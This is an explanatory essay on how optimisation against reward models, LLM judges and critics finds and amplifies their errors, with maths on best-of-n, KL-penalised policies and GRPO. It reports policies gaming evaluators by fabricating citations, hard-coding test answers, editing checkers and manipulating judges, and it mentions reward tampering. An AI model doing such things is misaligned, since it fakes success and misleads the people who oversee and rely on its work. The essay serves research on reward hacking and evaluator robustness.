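# How strong optimisation exploits a learned critic or judge

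## Learned evaluators and what it means to optimise against them

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model whose score developers use to train or steer another AI system. Developers use one when no formula captures what they want. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a program that explains contracts has no comparable measure of success, and people cannot grade every output produced during training. Instead, people grade a sample, and developers train a model to predict those grades and use it to grade the rest. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as a general way to build agents that act as their users intend. They assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

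The first assumption can fail because the score is only an estimate of what people want. A system optimised strongly enough to raise that score can find cases where the estimate is wrong.

### One turn of the training loop

The policy is the system being trained. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and the base policy is that distribution before any optimisation against the evaluator. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes many current methods within one framework, in which the policy generates outputs, the evaluator scores them, and a learning strategy uses the scores to change either the policy or its outputs.

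Suppose a policy has to explain a clause in a contract. It writes four answers, and the evaluator scores them 2, 3, 3 and 8. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm, takes the group's average score, here 4, as a baseline and subtracts it from each score, which leaves −2, −1, −1 and +4. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the answer with +4 more probable and the other three less probable. This process repeats many thousands of times with new prompts and answers.

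No lawyer is involved in this loop. The update improves the policy if the fourth answer deserved its 8. But the update would have the same size and direction if the answer were a confident fabrication that a lawyer would have given a 2, because the score is the algorithm's only information about quality.

### Reward models, judges and critics

A reward model is a network that gives an output a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a final layer that produces the score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that a person (or another AI system) preferred. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

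P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater prefers A, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Reward models supply the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train most early chat assistants. They can also rank finished answers when an assistant is responding to a user.

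An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or grade. A general model with a suitable prompt can do this, though developers also train models specifically to judge. The prompt often contains a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and replies True or False. A reply of True earns that criterion's reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual way of combining criteria, a weighted sum. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that passes only the first and last scores 4 out of 6, and a mistaken True on the second raises the score to 6.

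Some recent systems have been replacing reward models with judges. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models in this training phase. Simple rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy network serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this gives "highly robust scoring". To evaluate that claim, one would at least want to know what happens when the network has the same blind spot in both roles.

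The third kind of evaluator, the value critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an unfinished piece of work (half an answer, a position in a game, the posture of a robot), whereas the other two give grades. It is trained on the rewards that the policy's own attempts earned, so it can add its own errors to those of whatever supplied the rewards. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that RLHF made familiar, uses the critic as a baseline and makes an answer more likely if it earns more than the critic predicted. GRPO needs no critic because it uses the group average as the baseline. In robotics and game-playing, though, many algorithms train the policy to choose whichever action the critic rates highest, so the critic is the target and its mistakes matter in the same way as a reward model's.

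### The score, the true objective and the error

Three letters keep the rest of the argument short. V is the true objective, the worth of an output by the designers' own lights. U is the proxy score, the number that the evaluator gives. The error is the difference between them:

X = U − V

The invented contract answer had U = 8 and V = 2, so X = +6. An output like this, with a proxy score far above its true worth, is an exploit. Some papers, such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reverse the sign and define the gap as true reward minus proxy. The subtraction needs a common scale, which a reward model does not supply by itself. Only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model's zero point is arbitrary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) handled this by shifting every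 reward model so that the base policy's outputs scored zero on average.

Wang and colleagues trace X to compression. An evaluator reduces many considerations to one number, so outputs that differ in ways people care about, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. What is lost depends on the source of the feedback. Human raters disagree and attend to context, and a single score loses both the disagreement and the context. An AI judge passes on its own biases. An automatic checker that checks only the final answer ignores how the policy reached it.

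Gao and colleagues distinguish between a reward model's errors in predicting its training labels and the labels' own errors in capturing what people meant. Their example of the second kind is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. A reward model that perfectly reproduced those raters' approval would still have a large X on that behaviour, because fitting the labels better reduces only the first kind of error.

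### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise against an evaluator is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes the distribution of answers that reach the user without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, through the loop described above. Each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so the policy can move far from the base policy, whereas best-of-n searches close to it.

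To state how far a policy has moved, researchers use KL divergence, in units called nats. For each possible answer, take the new probability, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, and add up the results. Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer half the time and a flattering answer half the time, and after training the flattering answer comes up 90% of the time. The divergence is

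0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

If the flattering answer had started at 1% and risen to 50%, the figure would be about 1.61 nats. Making a rare answer common takes more nats than making a common answer dominant, but not enormously more.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a closed formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.64 nats for four samples, about 6 for a thousand, and about 10 for sixty thousand, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. In reinforcement learning, developers often maximise the average of U minus β times the KL divergence, where the constant β sets how heavily divergence is penalised.

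KL divergence is one measure of optimisation pressure, along with the number of samples or training steps. It works well for comparing runs of the same method, but poorly for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. A policy can drift in ways that add nats without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably and add very few.

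### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general worry is much older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

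- Regressional: the score is true value plus noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: the score tracks value over the range that people observed, and optimisation pushes outside that range. An evaluator that saw longer answers win may go on rewarding length well past the point where length helps.
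- Causal: score and value go together because of some common cause, and raising the score directly leaves the cause untouched. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding does not inform anyone.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, works on the measure. In a perhaps legendary case from colonial India, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

The regressional and extremal variants matter most for learned evaluators because selection alone can produce them, without an opponent or any intervention on a causal chain.

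The variants differ in how much harm they can do. Gao and colleagues analysed a simple regressional case in which the true objective V is normally distributed and the noise is independent of it and either normal or bounded. Part of every gain in the proxy U is then illusory, but V still rises on average as U rises. Regressional effects of this kind therefore cannot explain a true objective that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall they measured mainly to the extremal variant, as the policy's outputs left the region where the reward model had training data.

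They set the adversarial variant aside because they considered their GPT-3-family models too weak to manipulate an evaluator, and they warned that their trends might break once models became strong enough. That caveat matters more now than it did in 2022. Wang and colleagues (2026) list manipulating the judge and concealing errors among the typical patterns of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what its designers intended.

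### Wrong estimates, faulty rules and tampering

Reward hacking covers several failures that call for different repairs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The reward was a rule that somebody wrote, so a programmer who watches the boat can find the rule, see what it left out and rewrite it.

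Developers cannot fix an error in a learned evaluator by correcting a line of code, because the error is somewhere in the weights. They usually discover it when an input triggers it. They can add that input to the training data with the right label, which may well fix similar inputs too, but this does not guarantee that the evaluator will judge other inputs correctly.

Leike and colleagues classify both of these as reward gaming, where the agent exploits a reward that is wrong about some behaviour. They name adversarial examples as a possible source. These are inputs found by search that a model gets wrong although it handles ordinary inputs well. Gaming differs from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward: the feedback, the observations the reward model receives, the code, or the memory that holds the result. Super Mario World lets a player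 run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. A more accurate evaluator addresses gaming, while preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware. Even perfect security does not correct a score that the evaluator estimated wrongly.

Skalse and colleagues find the distinction "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could penalise tampering whenever the tampering leaves a trace in the function's input. In their description of the robot hand, the robot placed itself between the camera and the object. One could call that a misjudged image or a corrupted observation, and the choice matters little. The clear cases are still worth separating, because developers can hope to improve an evaluator's accuracy with more data and larger models, but not its security.

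Skalse and colleagues set a strict standard for how accurate an evaluator must be. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy scores a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the second robot. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does or one of the two gives every policy the same score. The theorem establishes only that some change of policy would raise the proxy score while making the true outcome worse. It doesn't establish whether training will lead to such a change, how far it would go, or how much harm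 it would do, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative.

In practice, developers rely on a weaker test. They collect ordinary outputs and count how often the evaluator's choices agree with people's. Even if agreement is high, the test has sampled X only over the outputs that the base policy tends to produce. Training then shifts the policy towards outputs with higher U, which the test may not have covered, so an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still fail as a target.

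## How selection makes rare errors common

Whether developers can ignore an evaluator's rare errors depends on how strongly they optimise the policy. As a simplified example, suppose that a fraction ε of the base policy's outputs, one in a million, are exploits, and that the evaluator scores every exploit above all the policy's other outputs. Someone reading a thousand outputs a day would take nearly three years, on average, to find an exploit.

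### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of its n draws is an exploit. A single draw misses with probability 1 − ε, and all n draws miss with probability (1 − ε)^n, so

P(exploit) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 10⁻⁶, this probability is about 0.1% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 1,000,000. While nε is small, the probability is close to nε, so taking ten times as many samples produces about ten times as many exploits. With the same policy and evaluator, a service that answered a million prompts would return about one exploit without selection and about a thousand with best-of-1,000.

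*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns output y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as probable as it was under the base policy. An exploit with a base rate of one in a billion is still negligible at n = 1,000, and Beirami and colleagues find that values of n below 1,000 already give very good trade-offs between quality and divergence from the base policy.

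The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far lower. If a policy has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) however large n is, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where the n draws rarely include the same answer twice, the formula is close to exact.

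One can also ask how many nats it takes to make exploits common by any method at all. Put every output into one of two groups, exploits and the rest. Raising the exploits' share from ε to p requires at least

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) nats.

If exploits make up a fraction ε = 10⁻⁶ of the original distribution, raising their share to p = 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least about 6.2 nats, and raising it to nearly 1 requires about 13.8. Best-of-n with a million samples raises the share to 63%, which requires at least 8.1 nats, but its divergence can be as high as 12.8. The extra divergence comes from favouring high scores within both the exploits and the other outputs.

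If exploits were a million times rarer, at 10⁻¹², a 50% chance of producing one would require at least 13.1 nats, about twice as many as before. Best-of-n would need a million times as many samples. Rarity therefore protects well against a method that must find exploits by random sampling, but much less against one that can shift probability towards them in some other way.

### The KL-penalised optimum

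The KL-penalised objective, average U minus β times the KL divergence, has a known optimum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the base policy, and ∝ means rescaling the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the exponentially tilted policy, which multiplies the base policy's probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. A smaller β makes that factor grow faster.

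If exploits score Δ points above the other outputs, which all score the same, the odds of an exploit under the tilted policy are

[ε/(1 − ε)] · exp(Δ/β)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a lead of Δ = 5 points, they come out as follows:

| β | Odds of an exploit | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 17 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 485 | 99.8% |

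Halving β from 1 to 0.5 leaves exploits at about one output in fifty, but halving it again to 0.25 makes nearly every output an exploit. Moving to exploits gains 5 points and incurs a penalty of β for each of 13.8 nats, so the gain and the penalty balance at β = 5/13.8, or about 0.36. The change is sharp because the exponential turns a small net advantage on either side of that value into a large difference in the odds.

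Skalse and colleagues point to published training curves, some from Atari games, in which the true reward rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. A switch of this kind would produce that curve, but other explanations are possible because training seldom reaches the exact optimum. The constant lead of 5 points is also a simplification, because real errors vary in size. If they are heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are only somewhat rarer than large ones, a steeper tilt keeps selecting larger errors.

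### Why test accuracy misses the problem

If one in a million of the base policy's outputs is an exploit (ε = 10⁻⁶), a test set of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of containing one. Graders who find no exploits in N outputs can be 95% confident only that the exploit rate is below about 3/N. To rule out a rate of one in a million with that confidence, they would have to grade about three million outputs without finding an exploit.

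Average error on the base policy's outputs can also hide the problem. Suppose the evaluator overrates exploits by 5 points and scores everything else perfectly. Its mean squared error on those outputs is 25 × 10⁻⁶, a root-mean-square error of 0.005 points, so it would look nearly flawless on any ordinary test. Under the tilted policy with β = 0.25, its average error is about 5 points.

For best-of-n, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how far apart the two quantities can be. They measure the evaluator by its mean squared error under the base policy, and the outcome by its regret, the true reward that the selected answer gives up compared with a good reference policy. Their upper limit on regret has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, since more draws mean more chances of a good answer. The other grows as

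√(n × mean squared error)

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable, so it can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of n. The typical error is the square root of that mean, so it can rise by at most a factor of √n.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases where regret grows at the rate this limit allows, by placing the errors on responses that the base policy rarely writes. Two evaluators with the same average error can therefore behave very differently as n rises, depending on where their errors lie. They note that in practice it may be impossible to know the n at which extra samples start to do harm, especially for a single prompt. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of selecting from the base policy's samples can avoid the loss altogether, and that the loss that a given average error can cause grows as good answers get further from what the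 base policy tends to write.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring the evaluator's accuracy by squared error. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the selected answer unchanged but makes the squared error a hundred times larger, and if the true scale stays fixed, the error may grow even when the ranking is perfect. They instead count how often the evaluator and the true objective disagree about which of two base-policy outputs is better, and they judge the result by how often it beats a base-policy output. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, which undercuts the claim by Huang and colleagues that a more elaborate method is needed. In their analysis, best-of-n still exploits the evaluator when n is large, so the present point holds. Counting disagreements may hide rare exploits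 even more thoroughly than squared error does, because in the simplified case exploits appear in only about two of every million pairs, and a five-point error counts no more than an error of a hundredth of a point.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different proportions of the labels flipped at random, and used each in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. They measured policy quality as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold evaluator directly. The rank correlation between test accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different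 quality.

For PPO, accuracy on answers near the top of the gold evaluator's range was the better predictor, while for best-of-n, accuracy in the middle of the range mattered more. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since PPO pushed the policy further. But these correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts rare exploits, because flipping labels at random is likely to spread errors over ordinary outputs, where a test can find them.

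Developers could try to estimate the risk of rare errors by extrapolating from small tests. The 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to do this for harmful model behaviour. The method identifies the queries in a small test set that are most likely to elicit the behaviour, then uses extreme-value statistics (the mathematics of maxima) to estimate the risk over a much larger number of queries. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, but training against an evaluator deliberately changes the outputs being evaluated. The paper also mentions the alternative of optimising for the rare behaviour during testing. For an evaluator, this would mean searching for outputs it misjudges before the policy finds them.

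### How reinforcement learning reaches an exploit

The tilted policy is the optimum of the objective, but reinforcement learning can move towards exploits only if some appear in training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective that weights each output by its probability under the current policy and by its reward. An output with a probability of one in a million therefore has almost no effect on the expected update, and it has no direct effect on an actual update unless it is sampled.

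*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a 2026 study of LLM judges, used 256 responses in each GRPO step and roughly 80,000 in a whole run. At that rate, an exploit that occurs once in a million responses would take about 3,900 steps to appear, and more than nine runs in ten would end without producing it. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about eight times in a run. Before training, the researchers planted strings that might fool a judge, at rates between 0.3% and 4%, and checked how often each judge accepted each string. They then tracked the expected number of rewarded responses per step. This depends on both how often the policy writes a string and how often the judge accepts it, so a string that always fools the judge is harmless if the policy never writes it.

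Experiments with correct answers support this, and they apply to exploits too because the learning algorithm responds only to the reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four algorithms started from a base policy that never solved the task. None learned anything, even though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a version that the base policy already solved about 20% of the time.

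A low starting probability can also slow learning without stopping it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three possible actions. When the best action started at 5% and the other two at 1% and 94%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When the best action started at 1% and the others at 5% and 94%, the policy drifted towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

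Once an exploit appears, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives a success a larger advantage the rarer it is in its group. If one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6; in a group of 64 it is about 7.9. The next round starts from a policy that is more likely to repeat the exploit, so the gains compound, whereas best-of-n multiplies an exploit's probability only once, by at most n. If each update raised the odds of an exploit by 10%, they would go from one in a million to even in about 145 updates.

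Reinforcement learning can also reach an exploit gradually, which best-of-n cannot do. Suppose the exploit for the policy that explains contracts needs an invented statute, a fake quotation from it and a tone of complete certainty. If each occurs independently in 1% of the base policy's answers, all three occur together in one answer in a million. If the evaluator rewards only the full combination, the policy has nothing to learn from until that answer comes up. But if the evaluator adds a point for each element, it will reward two or three examples of each in a batch of 256 answers. Training can then make each element common separately, and once each appears independently in half the answers, the full exploit appears in one in eight.

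Developers like smooth scores because they give the policy partial credit while it learns, but these scores also give partial credit for steps toward an exploit. The base rate of the finished exploit is therefore a poor predictor of how long the policy will take to reach it.

Two studies of coding tasks show how much else matters besides the base rate. The loopholes in both were faulty rules in test programs rather than errors of a learned evaluator, but the process of sampling and reinforcing is the same. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of two small language models on programming problems. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach the point of cheating in half their answers sooner. Drawing more samples per problem could make them reach it sooner, perhaps because the extra samples turn up rare cheats earlier. In one of the paper's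 two settings, the policy could pass by satisfying only the visible example tests. Among the answers that passed this way at the start, plain wrong programs were relatively common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded ones came to dominate.

Deng and colleagues also estimated how much reinforcing a cheat on one problem raised the rate of cheating on others. The value of ε for a given prompt can therefore be misleading, because the policy may learn an exploit on the one prompt where it comes easily and then use it everywhere.

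Earlier training can also supply the first examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and an editable program that checked the solution. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, a common way to clean such data, but cheating solutions pass by definition. The cheating rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but two of the larger models went on to cheat in 80 to 90% of their attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero.

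### When exploits stay rare

All of this assumed that exploits outscore good answers, and often they can't. A judge that replies True or False gives a successful exploit the same reward as a correct answer. Best-of-n, with ties broken at random, then picks an exploit with a probability of at most

ε/(ε + g)

where g is the rate at which the base policy writes correct answers that the judge accepts. If g is 10%, exploits never exceed about one output in 100,000, however large n becomes. On a problem so hard that g is one in ten million, they can reach 91%. The tilted policy obeys the same limit because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With a judge of this kind, then, the danger is greatest on problems that the policy can hardly solve. Deng and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why cheating took over early when training moved from easy problems to hard ones: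 correct answers became scarcer and competed less with the cheats.

Good answers may also score higher than exploits. If 1% of the base policy's outputs are good answers of this kind, the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit peaks at about 0.004%, near n = 100, and then falls as n increases further.

GRPO can exceed these limits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a fine-tuned policy trained against a flawed verifier that at first accepted 69.5% of its answers, though only 30.5% were correct. Removing the rejected answers would have left a set that was about 44% correct. After the policy had trained on 320 responses, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers and only 2.2% were correct, averaged over five runs. Exploits had displaced even correct answers that the verifier accepted, probably because an exploit that works on many problems is reinforced on all of them, while correct answers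 differ from one problem to the next. Wrong but accepted answers were already common at the start (39%), so the experiment provides evidence about how training amplifies exploits but little about how it discovers them.

The other assumption was that the policy can reach the exploits. Strictly, it always can, because a language model gives some positive probability to every finite text that its generation rules allow, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explains. But if an exploit consists of 20 particular tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes), and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole exploit has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. No training run will draw it by chance. Given a lead of 5 points, the tilted policy would still favour it once β fell below about 0.036. A real policy can therefore be much safer than the optimum of its objective, because the search that produced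 it was too weak to find that optimum. The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not account for this protection.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states the limit in statistical terms for methods that learn from stored samples of the base policy. If an output is rare under the base policy but nearly certain under the tilted policy, these methods need many stored samples to learn about it. For an exploit that the base policy produces one time in a million and the tilted policy would produce almost every time, a million stored samples are equivalent to about one sample from the tilted policy.

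If an exploit doesn't appear in a few samples, that is only weak evidence that the policy can't reach it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a policy failed all of its first eight attempts. The policy solved about 65% of them at least once later in training. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so some of these answers were never rare. The policy may have reached others through what it learned on different problems, and exploits could become reachable in the same way.

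A search that uses the evaluator's weights can find high-scoring inputs without relying on chance. It can calculate which small changes to an input would raise the score, make them, and repeat. This can produce inputs that the base policy would almost never write.

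## What adversarial examples in classifiers do and do not show

The best-known searches of this kind are attacks on image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and assigns a probability to each label it has learned, such as "ostrich" or "baseball". How much the resulting adversarial examples show about learned evaluators depends on why those examples exist and on how closely training a policy resembles attacking a classifier.

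### The first findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. The search used the network's weights to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the output. It succeeded for every network and every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all the photographs in one altered set as ostriches.

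Changes designed to fool the classifier left no handwritten digits correctly classified. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read but still left about half of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

Different networks also shared some of the errors. Changes designed to fool one small network made another, with half as many units per layer, misread 20.3% of the digits. Slightly larger random noise made it misread none. Some errors also carried over to networks trained on separate images.

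Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that the image resemble a real one. Their evolutionary algorithm altered images at random, kept those that the classifier labelled with the highest confidence, and repeated the process. This search needed only the classifier's scores. Within 50 generations, it produced patterns of static that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

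A classifier with 1,000 labels was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered pixels one by one, the median confidence across labels was about 22% after 20,000 generations. When it built images out of regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. The classifier was the same in both cases, so much of the difference came from which images the search could easily produce.

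Many of the successful images showed a distinctive part of an object but not the whole object. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Images often repeated such a part many times, and deleting the extra copies tended to lower the classifier's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier learns only to separate its labels, so it assigns a label even to regions of image space far from any training image. They thought a model of how probable an image is might help to reject such inputs. A KL penalty applies a similar idea to language models by lowering the reward for text that the base policy rarely produces.

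### Why small changes have large effects

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the phenomenon by simple addition. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, the total rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the sum rises by about 590m. If the shifts have random directions and the weights are all the same size, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is only about 1.5m.

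Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues used this near-linearity to design a single-step attack. One kind of network normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits, but under this attack it misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial version. It found that the two lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This counts against a strict version of the linear explanation, but many small effects can add up even if the network isn't exactly linear, and the success of the one-step attack suggests that they do.

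Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from ordinary mistakes. Suppose that someone adds random noise to a correctly classified image, changing every value independently by an amount with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Suppose too that a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can then cause an error. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which exceeds 2.33σ just 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original image. For an error rate μ, the general formula is

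distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The noisy copies lie much further away. Noise spread over n values has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 388σ for the 150,528 values of the colour image. A random change of that length causes an error one time in a hundred, but a change 167 times shorter is enough if it points straight at the boundary. Lower error rates help surprisingly little:

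| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

If errors become ten thousand times rarer, falling from one in a hundred to one in a million, best-of-n needs about ten thousand times as many draws to find one, but a directed search only has to go about twice as far.

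The flat boundary is also the favourable case, since a curved or jagged one can't keep the typical noisy image farther from the error region. A theorem about normal distributions implies that, whatever the shape of that region, at least half of the noisy images lie within the formula's distance of it.

Ford and colleagues found that most test images for several real networks lay close to the predicted relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies, which were typically about 31 away from the original, were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. Exceptions included a digit classifier that had become more resistant to small designed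 changes without making fewer errors in noise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a classifier makes these errors, it is often responding to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. With two labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network also learns useful features that an attacker can easily reverse.

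Their main experiment tested whether such features are useful on their own. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier gave it a new label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with their normal labels.

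With the new labels chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten labels, where guessing would get 10%. In a stricter version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps classify ordinary images.

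This may also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Consistent with this, the types of network that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls some of them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots that are specific to one set of weights and don't depend on predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

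These explanations are largely compatible. Ford and colleagues explain why the errors are so close, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why some of them recur across networks. But the difference between a bug and a predictive feature matters a great deal for repairing an evaluator. Suppose that good explanations of contracts usually cite a statute, and that a reward model has learned to favour citations. The citation is a useful feature, but a policy can fake it by inventing a statute. More training data of the same kind would confirm the pattern, and a second reward model would probably learn it too. An error peculiar to one set of weights is easier to deal with, because another model would be unlikely to share it.

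### Where classifier robustness stands

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and keeps generating new ones as the network changes. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

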